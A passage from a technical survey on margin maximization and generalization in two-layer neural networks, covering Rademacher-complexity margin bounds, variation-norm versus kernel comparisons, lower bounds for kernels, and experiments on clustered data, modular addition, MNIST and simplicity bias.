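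These are worst-case results, so gradient descent may still be fast on ordinary data, but a proof of fast margin maximization will almost certainly need assumptions about the data. No such proof for moving neurons and the logistic loss on separable data seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The recent theorem of Petit and colleagues again describes the possible limits of training without bounding the time to reach them. The running time therefore still appears to be an open question.

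## Statistical bounds: what a large margin guarantees

The optimization theorems hold for any labels the network can fit, including false ones, so they can't by themselves predict how well the network does on new inputs. Such a prediction also requires assuming that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under this assumption, a large normalized margin gives an upper bound on the test error that doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

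### From margin to test error

Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of functions of norm at most 1, and suppose that a function $f$ in this set has margin $\gamma$ on the training data. The usual proof replaces the error count, which jumps at zero, by a ramp:

$$\rho_\gamma(u)=\begin{cases}1 & u\le0\\ 1-u/\gamma & 0<u<\gamma\\ 0 & u\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

The ramp is never below the error count, so its average over the source is at least as large as the test error. Its average over the training examples is zero, because every $y_if(x_i)$ is at least $\gamma$. We still have to bound the gap between these two averages. Since $f$ depends on the training data, the bound has to hold for every function in $\mathcal F$ at once.

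The Rademacher complexity measures how large this gap can be. Let $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$ be fair coin flips with values $+1$ and $-1$. Then

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_if(x_i).$$

This is large if, for most sequences of coin flips, $\mathcal F$ contains a function that matches them well. The gap is at most twice the complexity of the ramped functions, plus a term for an unlucky sample. The ramp has a slope of at most $1/\gamma$, so it multiplies the complexity by at most $1/\gamma$. For a value of $\gamma$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

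$$\mathbb P\big(yf(x)\le0\big)\ \le\ \frac{2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)}{\gamma}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In practice, one knows the margin only after training. The remedy is to prove the bound for a whole series of margins, each half the previous one, and then round the actual margin down to the nearest. This doubles the first term and adds a small one. The result is a theorem that Koltchinskii and Panchenko proved in 2002 and Chizat and Bach use in the form

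$$\mathbb P\big(yf(x)<0\big)\ \le\ \frac{4\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)}{\gamma}+\sqrt{\frac{\log\log_2(4C/\gamma)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $C$ is the largest value that any $|f(x)|$ can take.

The bound also applies to networks that haven't reached the largest possible margin. For a network at 88% of that margin, the bound's main term is only 14% larger than for the max-margin classifier. Slow convergence over the last few percent of the margin therefore matters little for this kind of guarantee.

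### Why the number of neurons drops out

A function in the unit ball of the variation norm is a weighted average of neurons on the unit sphere. An average can't match the coin flips better than the best neuron in it does, so

$$\sup_{\|f\|_{\mathcal F_1}\le1}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_if(x_i)=\max_{\theta\in\mathbb S}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\,\phi(\theta,x_i).$$

The whole ball is thus no more complex than a single neuron. For a ReLU neuron on the unit sphere, the product of $|b|$ and the length of $(a,c)$ is at most $\tfrac12$. The ReLU's slope is at most 1, so one can replace it by a linear function at the cost of a factor of 2 for the two signs of $b$. What remains is the average length of $\sum_i\varepsilon_i(x_i,1)$. If every input has length at most $R$, this gives

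$$\mathrm{Rad}_n\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{R^2+1}{n}}.$$

A network with 1,000 neurons and 15 inputs has 17,000 weights, but neither the neuron count nor the weight count appears in the formula. Chizat and Bach use the simpler form $1/\sqrt n$, which suits inputs scaled to a length of about 1. The main term is then $4/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, which falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds $16/\gamma^2$, or 1,600 examples for $\gamma=0.1$.

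The same estimate covers the kernel norm, since its unit ball lies inside the variation-norm ball, apart from the factor of 2 explained earlier. The difference in this bound between training both layers and training only the output layer must therefore come from the margins. Apart from that factor, the margin can only grow when moving from $\mathcal F_2$ to the larger space $\mathcal F_1$, but the variation-norm problem is computationally much harder to solve.

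Ji and Telgarsky's analysis of lazy training removes the dependence on width in another way. If no neuron moves further than $\rho$ from its starting point, the complexity is at most $\rho\sqrt m/\sqrt n$ for inputs of length 1. Their optimization theorem limits $\rho$ to a multiple of $1/\sqrt m$, so the width $m$ cancels.

### Classes that separate in a few hidden dimensions

To turn this into a statement about data, one needs to know how large the margin is. Chizat and Bach measure how far apart the classes are after a projection onto $r$ dimensions:

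$$\Delta_r=\sup_P\ \inf_{y_i\ne y_k}\ \|Px_i-Px_k\|,$$

where $P$ ranges over the orthogonal projections of rank $r$. If $\Delta_2$ is nearly as large as $\Delta_d$, two directions in the data are enough to tell the classes apart, even if nobody knows which two.

They then construct a function with a large margin. Suppose first that $r=d$, so that no projection is needed.

- Take a function that equals $+2$ on the positive examples and $-2$ on the negative ones, and falls to zero halfway to the other class. Its slope is at most $4/\Delta_d$.
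- Approximate it to within 1 by a function $\hat f$ of kernel norm $N$. Then $y_i\hat f(x_i)\ge1$ for every example, so $\hat f/N$ has norm at most 1 and margin at least $1/N$.
- An approximation theorem from Bach's earlier work on convex neural networks gives the required $N$. With $\eta=4R/\Delta_d$ and logarithms ignored, it asks that $\eta\,(N/\eta)^{-2/(d+1)}$ be at most a constant, which makes $N$ proportional to $\eta^{(d+3)/2}$.

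If the classes separate in $r$ dimensions, the same construction works inside that subspace with $r$ in place of $d$. A network can represent the result at no extra variation norm by using only neurons whose hidden weights lie in the subspace. The kernel norm can't exploit this, since it spreads the neurons uniformly over all $d$ dimensions, and almost none of them lie near the subspace. The margins therefore satisfy

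$$\gamma_1\ \gtrsim\ \Big(\frac{\Delta_r}{R}\Big)^{\frac{r+3}{2-\epsilon}},\qquad \gamma_2\ \gtrsim\ \Big(\frac{\Delta_d}{R}\Big)^{\frac{d+3}{2-\epsilon}},$$

as long as the classes aren't too far apart. The constants depend on the dimension in the exponent and on $\epsilon$, a number between 0 and 1 that absorbs the logarithms.

Combined with the margin bound, this gives Chizat and Bach's generalization theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the max-margin classifier for the variation norm has a test error of at most

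$$\frac{C_\epsilon(r)}{\sqrt n}\Big(\frac R{\Delta_r}\Big)^{(r+3)/(2-\epsilon)}$$

plus two smaller terms like those in the margin bound, which hardly depend on $R/\Delta_r$. For the kernel norm the theorem gives the same bound only with $r=d$.

Here $\Delta_r$ is a property of the data distribution, while the margin depends on the sample, so the proof needs the sample's $\Delta_r$ to be at least as large as the distribution's. Chizat and Bach print this inequality reversed in the main text and the appendix, which looks like a misprint. The correct condition holds automatically if the distribution's $\Delta_r$ is the smallest distance over all the pairs it can produce, because a sample contains only some of those pairs.

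The theorem describes the max-margin classifier but not how the neurons change during training. Hajjar and Chizat (2023) point out in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks* that it leaves open whether gradient descent learns the subspace.

### What the theorem gives for 256 examples

In the data Chizat and Bach simulated, two of 15 coordinates determine the label. In those two coordinates, the inputs fall into nine discs on a grid, with gaps of $1/8$ between neighbours, and each disc has a random label. The other 13 coordinates are noise. So $r=2$ and $\Delta_2=1/8$, and one can take $R=\sqrt{15}$. With constants left out and $\epsilon$ close to zero, the main terms are as follows.

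| Norm | Exponent | $(R/\Delta)^{\text{exponent}}$ | Divided by $\sqrt{256}$ | Examples needed to bring it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation norm | 2.5 | about 5,000 | about 330 | 29 million |
| Kernel norm | 9 | $2.6\times10^{13}$ | $1.6\times10^{12}$ | $7\times10^{26}$ |

Both values at $n=256$ are far above 1, so neither bound limits the error with that many examples. Every input lies within $\sqrt{15}/2$ of the origin, but using this tighter radius only lowers the first factor to about 940, or 59 after division by 16. The theorem does show how the guarantee scales with dimension. Adding noise coordinates raises $R$ but leaves the exponent at 2.5 for the variation norm, while the exponent for the kernel norm keeps rising.

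The bound is also loose in its dependence on $n$. A classifier that was given the nine discs and copied the label of any training example in the same disc as the test point would make no errors once every disc had an example. With 256 examples, the chance that some disc has none is less than one in a trillion. Chizat and Bach note that the test error can fall exponentially with $n$ in such problems, so the $1/\sqrt n$ rate isn't the best possible.

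The table also exaggerates the gap between the two norms. The kernel's factor uses the smallest possible distance between the classes, 0.125, but among 256 random points in 15 dimensions, the closest pair with opposite labels is, by a rough estimate, about 0.7 apart. Using this distance instead would lower the kernel's factor to around 5 million.

More fundamentally, both rows are upper bounds. A worse upper bound for the kernel classifier doesn't show that its error is larger, since the bound may be loose. Showing that would require a lower bound on the kernel classifier's error.

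### A task on which kernels need more data

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved such a lower bound in *Regularization Matters*. In their example, the first two coordinates of the input are equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. The label is $+1$ in the first two cases and $-1$ in the last two. The other $d-2$ coordinates are random signs independent of the label.

Four neurons compute the label exactly:

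$$\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,-x_1)-\max(0,x_2)-\max(0,-x_2)=|x_1|-|x_2|=y.$$

The squared weights sum to 8, so the normalized margin is at least $1/8$ for every $d$. Each input has length $\sqrt{d-1}$, and the network has no offsets, so the complexity is at most $\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$. The main term of the margin bound is therefore at most $32\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$, and the number of examples needed for a given error grows in proportion to $d$.

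Wei and colleagues proved that if the number of examples is below some constant multiple of $d^2$, then with high probability over the sample, every function of the form $\sum_i\beta_iK(x_i,x)$, where $K$ is the tangent kernel, misclassifies at least a fixed share of new inputs. The coefficients $\beta_i$ are arbitrary, so the result covers the kernel support vector machine and any other method that produces a function of this form. It also holds for an infinitely wide network and for any relative scale of the two layers at initialization.

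Writing the label as $x_1^2-x_2^2$ helps explain the $d^2$. The kernel depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, so it treats all quadratic functions of the inputs alike, and there are $d(d+1)/2$ independent products of coordinates. As Wei and colleagues describe the obstacle, the kernel averages over infinitely many random neurons, and concentrating on the few informative ones would require a very large kernel norm.

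The lower bound is tight up to logarithmic factors, because Ji and Telgarsky show that stochastic gradient descent with the infinitely wide network's tangent kernel reaches any fixed accuracy with about $d^2$ examples.

The size of the difference in practice depends on the constants. The network's bound falls below 1 only at about $1{,}024\,d$ examples, which is fewer than $d^2$ only if $d$ is above about 1,000. The network may do better than the kernel at much smaller $d$, but these theorems don't prove it.

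### Weight decay and a flow with noise

Wei and colleagues' upper bound applies to the network that minimizes the logistic loss plus a small penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$. They prove that the minimizer's normalized margin approaches the largest margin the architecture allows as $\lambda$ goes to zero. This holds for any homogeneous network whose output is continuous in its weights, whatever its depth or width.

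The reason is visible in an approximation they give for small $\lambda$. For a two-layer network whose weights have normalized margin $\gamma$, the objective is roughly

$$e^{-\gamma\|w\|^2}+\lambda\|w\|^2.$$

At a given norm, the loss falls exponentially as the margin grows. When $\lambda$ is small, the best norm is large, so even a slightly larger margin matters more than anything else.

The largest margin can't fall when the network gets wider, since a wider network can set its extra neurons to zero. The bound for the max-margin classifier therefore never gets worse with width. For two-layer networks, it stops improving by $n$ neurons, because some max-margin function for the variation norm needs at most $n$ neurons.

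This theorem applies to a global minimum, which gradient descent may not find. For infinitely wide networks, Wei and colleagues analyse a modified flow that constantly replaces a tiny share of the neurons with new ones in random directions. If the neurons are smooth, this flow gets within $\epsilon$ of the minimum in time proportional to $d^2/\epsilon^4$, up to factors polynomial in $\log(1/\epsilon)$, the number of examples and the initial excess loss. The new neurons ensure that some mass always lies in a useful direction, where it grows exponentially.

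The running time is polynomial, but the result doesn't apply to networks of practical width. The rate of replacement is exponentially small in $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. With $d=15$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it is about $10^{-15}$ even if we set an unspecified polynomial factor in the exponent to 1. At that rate, a network with a thousand neurons would practically never replace a neuron.

### Parity of two bits

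Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, studies a close relative of this task. Every coordinate of the input is $\pm1/\sqrt d$, and the label is the product of the signs of two of them. Four neurons again suffice, since

$$|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|=\pm\frac2{\sqrt d},$$

with the sign of the label. If the hidden vectors have length 1 and the absolute output weights add up to 1, the margin is $1/\sqrt{8d}$. For the tangent kernel, Telgarsky proves a margin of at least $1/(50d)$, and the lower bound of Wei and colleagues implies that the dependence on $d$ can't be much better.

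To compare the numbers of examples, Telgarsky uses a sharper margin bound. For every width and all weights with a positive smoothed normalized margin $\tilde\gamma$, the test error is at most of order

$$\frac{(\log n)^3}{n\tilde\gamma^2}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound uses the fact that the network makes no training errors. Apart from the logarithms, its first term is the square of the earlier main term. Reaching a test error of $\epsilon$ therefore takes about $d/\epsilon$ examples with the larger margin and $d^2/\epsilon$ with the kernel margin. However, the gain appears only in very large samples. With $\gamma=0.1$ and the unspecified constant set to 1, the new bound improves on $4/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ only beyond about 400 million examples.

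Reaching the larger margin by training is the difficult part. Telgarsky compares several analyses of the parity task in a table that leaves out constants and logarithms. One is by Barak and colleagues, whose method takes a single step on the hidden layer and then trains only the output layer.

| Analysis | Training method | Width | Examples for test error $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | Stochastic gradient descent, lazy | $d^8$ | $d^2/\epsilon$ |
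| Telgarsky | Stochastic gradient descent | $d^2$ | $d^2/\epsilon$ |
| Barak and colleagues | Stochastic gradient descent in two phases | Constant | $d^4/\epsilon^2$ |
| Wei and colleagues | Flow with noise | Infinite | $d/\epsilon$ |
| Chizat and Bach | Gradient flow, if it converges | Infinite | $d/\epsilon$ |
| Telgarsky | Gradient flow on neuron sizes only | $d^d$ | $d/\epsilon$ |

No row combines a moderate width with $d/\epsilon$ examples. The last row is for a network in which each neuron's direction stays fixed and only its two scalar weights train. Its final normalized margin is at least a quarter of the best possible one, and the proof doesn't assume convergence. But the network must be wide enough for some random neuron to start near each useful direction. For $d=20$, the theorem requires about $10^{35}$ neurons.

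Telgarsky has a related result for neurons that can change direction, when the data lie in narrow clusters extremely far apart. It also requires a width exponential in $d$.

The result for ordinary stochastic gradient descent has large explicit constants. For $d=20$ and a test error of 0.1, it requires about 26 billion examples and 3 trillion neurons, although the task has only about a million different inputs. The theorem is therefore informative about scaling but not about the error of an actual network.

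### A guaranteed margin at finite width

Telgarsky's analysis also adds something to the theory of finite networks. Lyu and Li proved that the smoothed margin never falls once the network fits its data, but it could start out arbitrarily small. For a network with initial weights of the usual size and a width of at least

$$\Big(\frac{640\log(n/\delta)}{\gamma}\Big)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the tangent-kernel margin, Telgarsky proves that gradient flow eventually has a normalized margin of at least $\gamma^2/4096$ and keeps it.

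The proof bounds the increase in the margin by multiplying the length of its gradient by the distance the weights travel. As long as the weights stay within about $\gamma\sqrt m/32$ of their starting point, the gradient of the smoothed margin has length at least $\gamma\sqrt m/4$. After fitting the data, the weights travel at least another $\gamma\sqrt m/64$ before leaving this region, so the unnormalized margin rises by at least $\gamma^2m/256$. The squared norm of all the weights is of order $m$ at that point, so dividing by it gives a lower bound of order $\gamma^2$ on the normalized margin, which doesn't depend on the width.

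The weights move a total distance proportional to $\sqrt m$, far more than lazy training allows. Even so, the guaranteed margin depends on the tangent kernel's margin and may be much smaller than the maximum variation-norm margin.

This is enough to rule out some of the bad KKT points described earlier. Telgarsky constructs data in two narrow cones, all with the same label, for which a linear classifier is a KKT point with a small margin. A sufficiently wide network ends with a strictly larger margin. This result is compatible with the counterexample of Lyu and colleagues, in which three added points trap the network at a linear classifier, because that counterexample uses arbitrarily small initial weights.

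### Faster rates and exact errors

Rates much faster than $1/n$ are possible for classifiers trained in other ways. *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers* (Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) studies deep networks that minimize the square loss plus a penalty on the weights. It assumes a hard-margin condition on the labels, not the classifier. The condition requires some $\delta>0$ such that $|\eta(x)|>\delta$ for essentially every input $x$, where $\eta(x)$ is the average label at $x$.

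Under this condition, an estimate of $\eta$ has the wrong sign only where it is off by more than $\delta$. An estimate accurate to within $\delta$ everywhere therefore gives a perfect classifier, and the probability of a worse estimate falls exponentially with $n$. The remaining error depends on how well networks can approximate $\eta$. Tepakbong and colleagues obtain an excess error of order $n^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily large if $\eta$ is smooth enough in a suitable sense. If a network of the chosen architecture can represent $\eta$ exactly, the rate becomes exponential.

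Noiseless labels satisfy the condition, since $\eta$ is then always $+1$ or $-1$. But these rates hold for global minimizers of a penalized square loss and don't transfer to max-margin classifiers. They also don't explain an advantage of networks over kernels. Tepakbong and colleagues cite earlier proofs of similarly fast rates for kernel methods, including exponential rates for lazily trained networks.

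Another approach is to calculate the test error exactly instead of bounding it. In 2019 Montanari, Ruan and colleagues derived the limiting test error of the max-margin linear classifier for Gaussian inputs, as the numbers of examples and features grow in a fixed ratio. A version for random features describes a network with a frozen hidden layer. With exact errors, one can compare two classifiers without worrying that one bound is looser than the other. However, these calculations require a specific model of the data and cover only fixed features, so they don't apply to the variation-norm classifier.

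### Random labels

A margin bound has to become useless when the labels are coin flips, since no classifier can then predict new labels better than chance. The definition of Rademacher complexity shows that it does. The smallest of $n$ numbers can't exceed their average, so for random labels $\varepsilon_i$,

$$\max_{\|f\|\le1}\ \min_i\ \varepsilon_if(x_i)\ \le\ \max_{\|f\|\le1}\ \frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_if(x_i).$$

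The average of the right-hand side over all coin flips is the complexity of the norm ball on these inputs, so the largest margin on random labels is on average at most this complexity. With probability at least three quarters, this margin is at most four times the complexity, which makes the main term of the bound at least 1.

Ji and Telgarsky bound the margin under random labels for the tangent kernel of the hidden layer. For $n$ inputs of length 1, the squared margin averages at most $1/(2n)$ over the labels, so the margin is at most $\sqrt{5/n}$ with probability at least 0.9. Their paper gives the smaller bound $1/\sqrt{20n}$, which cannot hold in general because orthogonal inputs have a margin of exactly $1/\sqrt{2n}$ for every choice of labels. Their conclusion depends only on the order $1/\sqrt n$, which is correct.

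With true labels, the margin can stay large as the sample grows if a function with small norm can represent the labeling rule. For example, when a linear classifier separates the source distribution with margin $\gamma_0$, the tangent-kernel margin stays above $\gamma_0/2$ for any number of examples. The margin can therefore distinguish a real pattern from random labels, even though a wide network fits both perfectly.

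### A few wrong labels

Even one wrong label can make the bound useless. If two inputs are a distance $h$ apart, a function with a variation norm of at most 1 changes by at most $h/2$ between them. If their labels are opposite, the function must change by at least twice the margin, so $\gamma_1\le h/4$. A wrong label at a distance of 0.01 from a correctly labelled example therefore limits the margin to 0.0025, and the main term $4/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ stays above 1 until $n$ exceeds 2.5 million. More examples also bring inputs closer together, which lowers the limit further.

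The ramp argument still works for a classifier that ignores the wrong labels. The average ramp loss on the training set is then at most the share of examples with a margin below $\gamma$. If 2% of the labels are wrong and the network has margin at least $\gamma$ on all the others, the bound rises by only 0.02. A penalty or early stopping may produce such a network, but unlimited training on the logistic loss fits every label it can, including the wrong ones.

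Some methods tolerate many wrong labels. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, $|\eta(x)|$ is 0.8 everywhere, so the hard-margin condition of Tepakbong and colleagues still holds. A network that estimates $\eta$ can then classify every new input correctly.

A max-margin classifier that fits wrong labels doesn't have to predict badly either. Suppose that input $i$ is $y_i^*\mu+\xi_i$, where $y_i^*$ is the true label, $\mu$ is a direction common to all the inputs, and $\xi_i$ is a private part of length $L$ at right angles to $\mu$ and to every other private part. Flip a share $p$ of the training labels. Scaled so that $y_if(x_i)=1$ on every training example, the linear max-margin classifier has the output

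$$f(\mu)=(1-2p)\,\frac{n\|\mu\|^2}{L^2+n\|\mu\|^2}.$$

This is positive whenever fewer than half the labels are wrong. If a new input's private part is at right angles to all the others, the classifier outputs $y^*f(\mu)$, which has the correct sign. The classifier fits each wrong label through that example's private part, which doesn't occur in any new input.

Suppose $n$ is large and $n\|\mu\|^2=100L^2$. The main term of the margin bound is about 0.40 when all the labels are correct and about 2.4 when 10% of them are wrong, although the classifier still gets every new input right in the second case.

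The example requires more dimensions than training points. With few dimensions, the training inputs don't each have a separate component that the classifier can use to fit a wrong label, so a classifier that fits one also misclassifies new inputs close to it. The optimizer can also matter, as it did when Braun and colleagues compared gradient descent with an idealized version of Muon on data with some wrong labels.

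## Simulations and measurements on trained networks

The statistical bounds are vacuous for 256 examples, so only experiments can show how well max-margin networks predict at such sample sizes. In a simulation, researchers know the rule behind the labels. For a few algebraic tasks they can also calculate the largest possible margin, but on real images they can only measure the margin that training reached.

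### Nine clusters hidden among noise coordinates

Chizat and Bach compared training both layers with training only the output layer, in ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons. They used the clustered data described earlier, with nine randomly labeled discs in the first two coordinates and noise in the others. A straight line can separate the classes in only 26 of the 512 labelings, so nearly every run needs a nonlinear boundary.

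At $d=2$, where there are no noise coordinates, Chizat and Bach drew the decision boundaries for four random training sets. Training both layers gave boundaries made of straight pieces that meet at corners. A ReLU network's boundary can bend only where a neuron switches on or off, so long straight pieces mean that few distinct neurons affect the boundary, as the variation norm predicts. The boundaries from training only the output layer looked smooth, as the kernel norm predicts. These plots confirm only the general shape of the boundaries. A stricter test would compare each trained network with an exact solution of its max-margin problem, which is feasible to compute with two inputs.

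For higher dimensions, Chizat and Bach measured test error averaged over 20 runs, first varying the number of examples with $d$ fixed at 15, then varying $d$ with 256 examples. Training both layers gave the lower error in both comparisons. They published the results as curves, without a table of values. In their workshop version, *Analysis of Gradient Descent on Wide Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), the number of examples runs from about 100 to 500 and the error axis from 0 to 0.5, the error rate of random guessing.

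The error still depended on the number of noise coordinates, which Chizat and Bach note is consistent with their theorem. On these data, the main term of the variation-norm bound grows like $d^{1.25}$, so it is about 5.7 times larger with 20 coordinates than with 5.

The two networks differ only in which layers are trained, so the experiment shows that training the hidden layer reduces the error on these data. The reduction may not come from a larger margin, since training the hidden layer also changes many other properties of the network. The data also have a structure that suits the variation norm, with two informative directions and many useless ones. A rule that depends slightly on every coordinate could favour the kernel, much as the L2 solution beat the L1 solution in the misgrokking experiment.

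The last simulation measured the variation-norm margin after training both layers, for widths from 10 to 1,000, with 30 fresh samples at each width. According to the infinite-width theorem, this margin should approach $\gamma_1$ as the network gets wider. But $\gamma_1$ is unknown for these samples, because computing it in 15 dimensions requires the hard search described earlier. Margins that stop rising with width could therefore be close to $\gamma_1$ or could have leveled off below it.

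The measured margins are on the order of 0.01, so with 256 examples the main term $4/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ of the margin bound is about 25. The bound is therefore vacuous for these networks, even with the measured margin instead of the theorem's pessimistic estimate.

### Tasks with a known maximum margin

For some highly symmetric tasks, mathematicians can calculate the largest margin by hand and compare it with the margin of a trained network. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, did this for addition modulo a prime $p$. Their network squares the input to each neuron:

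$$f(a,b)=\sum_j (u_{j,a}+v_{j,b})^2\,w_j.$$

Here $u_{j,a}$ is neuron $j$'s weight on $a as the first number, $v_{j,b}$ is its weight on $b$ as the second number, and $w_j$ is the vector of its weights on the scores of the $p$ possible answers. The margin is the smallest value, over all pairs $(a,b)$, of the correct answer's score minus the highest score of a wrong answer.

Multiplying a neuron's weights by $r$ multiplies its output by $r^3$, so Morwani and colleagues measure the network by its $L_{2,3}$ norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. This is the counterpart of the variation norm for such neurons. Cubing the lengths counts each neuron in proportion to the output it can produce, as squaring them does for ReLU neurons.

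The proof uses the two-player game from the infinite-width theorem. By symmetry, a good guess is that the opponent puts equal weight on all $p^2$ pairs. Averaged over these pairs and over the wrong answers, a neuron's margin is

$$\frac{2}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_{k\ne0}\hat u(k)\,\hat v(k)\,\hat w(-k),$$

where $\hat u(k)$ is the discrete Fourier transform of $u$, which measures how much of frequency $k$ the weights contain. Each term multiplies three such amounts, while the norm limits the sum of their squares. If a neuron splits its weights evenly between two frequencies, each frequency contributes only $(1/2)^{3/2}\approx0.35$ of what a pure one would, so the total falls to 71%. The best neurons are therefore pure waves, in which $u$, $v$ and $w$ are cosines of a single frequency and the phase of $w$ is the sum of the other two phases.

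A suitable combination of $4(p-1)$ such neurons has the same margin on every pair. The opponent then can't gain by changing the weights, which proves that the largest margin is

$$\gamma^*=\sqrt{\frac2{27}}\ \frac1{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}.$$

For $p=71$, this takes 280 neurons and the margin is 0.00046. Every max-margin network must also use all 35 available frequencies. Morwani and colleagues construct a network that fits every pair without pure waves, but its margin is smaller.

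A network trained with a small penalty on the $L_{2,3}$ norm developed the predicted waves. Its margin approached the calculated maximum. Every frequency appeared in the network, and each neuron's input weights had almost all their power at a single frequency.

A similar calculation works for sparse parity, where the label is the product of $k$ out of $n$ input signs. Each neuron now raises its input to the power $k$, and the matching norm is $L_{2,k+1}$. Averaged over all inputs, the margin of a neuron with the right signs is $\sqrt2\,k!$ times the length of its output weights times the absolute values of its $k$ relevant input weights. Weight on irrelevant bits uses up norm without adding anything. The product of $k+1$ numbers with a fixed sum of squares is largest when they are equal, so

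$$\gamma^*=k!\,\sqrt{2(k+1)^{-(k+1)}}.$$

The number of irrelevant bits doesn't appear in this formula. For $k=4$ the largest margin is about 0.61, and eight neurons are enough to reach it. When a network was trained on the parity of four out of ten bits, its margin approached this value, and its largest neurons had equal weights on the four relevant bits. Morwani and colleagues found similar agreement for combining reorderings of five objects, a task with 120 possible answers.

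Unlike the cluster simulation, these experiments compare trained networks with a known optimum, so they show that gradient descent can nearly solve a nonconvex margin problem. They provide no evidence about test error, because the training set contains every possible input. Training also included an explicit penalty, so the relevant theory is Wei and colleagues' theorem, which links small penalties to the largest margin at global minima, and not a theorem about the implicit bias of unpenalized training.

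The match was also less exact in a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, the kind discussed here. The strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's power. Since the theorem doesn't cover ReLU neurons, the other 10% could be part of the max-margin solution for a ReLU network, or training might not have finished.

### Margins on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Lyu and Li tracked the margins of deeper networks on real images. Their main model was a four-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST. They removed all bias terms except those in the first layer, which makes the output homogeneous in the weights, and divided the margin by the product of the layers' Euclidean norms.

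With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. Its normalized margin then kept rising, but reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. To speed up this growth, Lyu and Li made the learning rate inversely proportional to the loss. They also reduced the rate and repeated the epoch whenever the loss failed to fall. The loss eventually became so small that they had to rewrite the computation to keep it from rounding to zero.

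| Epochs | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.0000565 | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.0000950 | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The margin grew by a factor of 21. This lowers a bound proportional to $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ as much as using a training set more than 400 times as large. Yet the network misclassified about 20 more of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, the margin of a deeper VGG-type network also rose considerably, while test accuracy changed only a little.

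These measurements confirm that the margin keeps growing after a network fits its data, but they are evidence, though not decisive, against the simple idea that a larger margin means fewer errors. All the rows describe one network that already fitted its training data at epoch 38, so the table can't show any benefit from the margin gained before then. An accuracy of 99.3% also leaves little room for improvement. The product of layer norms in a deep network isn't the variation norm, so the result doesn't directly test the theory for two layers.

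Another definition of margin may predict test error better. Lyu and Li cite a 2020 paper by Wei and Ma in which enlarging what they call the all-layer margin improved generalization. This result bears more directly on causation than a correlation does, although a training method that enlarges one kind of margin may also change other properties that affect generalization.

*Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), an essay on research methods, uses margin growth as an example of a testable signature, a pattern that should appear in large networks if a theoretical idea applies to them. The normalized margin of the last layer's features should keep rising after the training error reaches zero, while the last layer turns towards the support vector machine solution. Finding this signature would support the claim that training increases the margin, but it would take a separate test to show whether the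 increase improves predictions.

### Reliance on a few directions

The variation-norm theorem also has consequences that one can test without measuring margins. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) used the theorem's ReLU version to predict which inputs a network will ignore.

They assume that the coordinates are independent once the label is known. The first coordinate separates the classes linearly. It is at least $\gamma$ for positive examples and at most $-\gamma$ for negative ones, with $\gamma\ge1$. No other coordinate separates the classes linearly, because each can be 0 for negative examples and either $+1$ or $-1$ for positive ones. At least one of them must still determine the label by a nonlinear rule. If training converges and meets the theorem's technical conditions, the network ends up with two neurons and computes, up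 to a constant factor,

$$\max(0,\ 1+\gamma x_1)-\max(0,\ 1-\gamma x_1).$$

This function depends only on the first coordinate, $x_1$. Suppose that $\gamma=1$ and that 99 other coordinates are all close to 0 for one class and close to $\pm1$ for the other. The classes are then about 10 apart. A classifier that adds up the absolute values of those 99 coordinates could keep the same prediction under any change to the input of length up to about 5, but the trained network changes its prediction when $x_1$ alone moves by little more than 1.

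To look for this behaviour in real images, Morwani and colleagues used a frozen ResNet-50, a deep network already trained on a large image collection. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons on its 2,048 output features. They then picked a few directions in feature space and combined the features of two random images, taking the components along those directions from the first image and everything else from the second. If the two-layer network relies only on the chosen directions, it should still predict the first image's label.

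The experiments used four datasets. Two were Imagenette, which has ten classes of photographs, and a two-class version of it. The third was Waterbirds, where the task is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. The fourth was MNIST-CIFAR, where each input joins a digit to a photograph, and either one is enough to predict the label. The table gives the number of chosen directions, the accuracy on ordinary images, and the accuracy on mixed images, scored against the first image's label.

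| Dataset | Mean-field scaling: directions | Ordinary | Mixed | Lazy training: directions | Ordinary | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 1 | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 15 | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 6 | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 2 | 99.7% | 99.5% |

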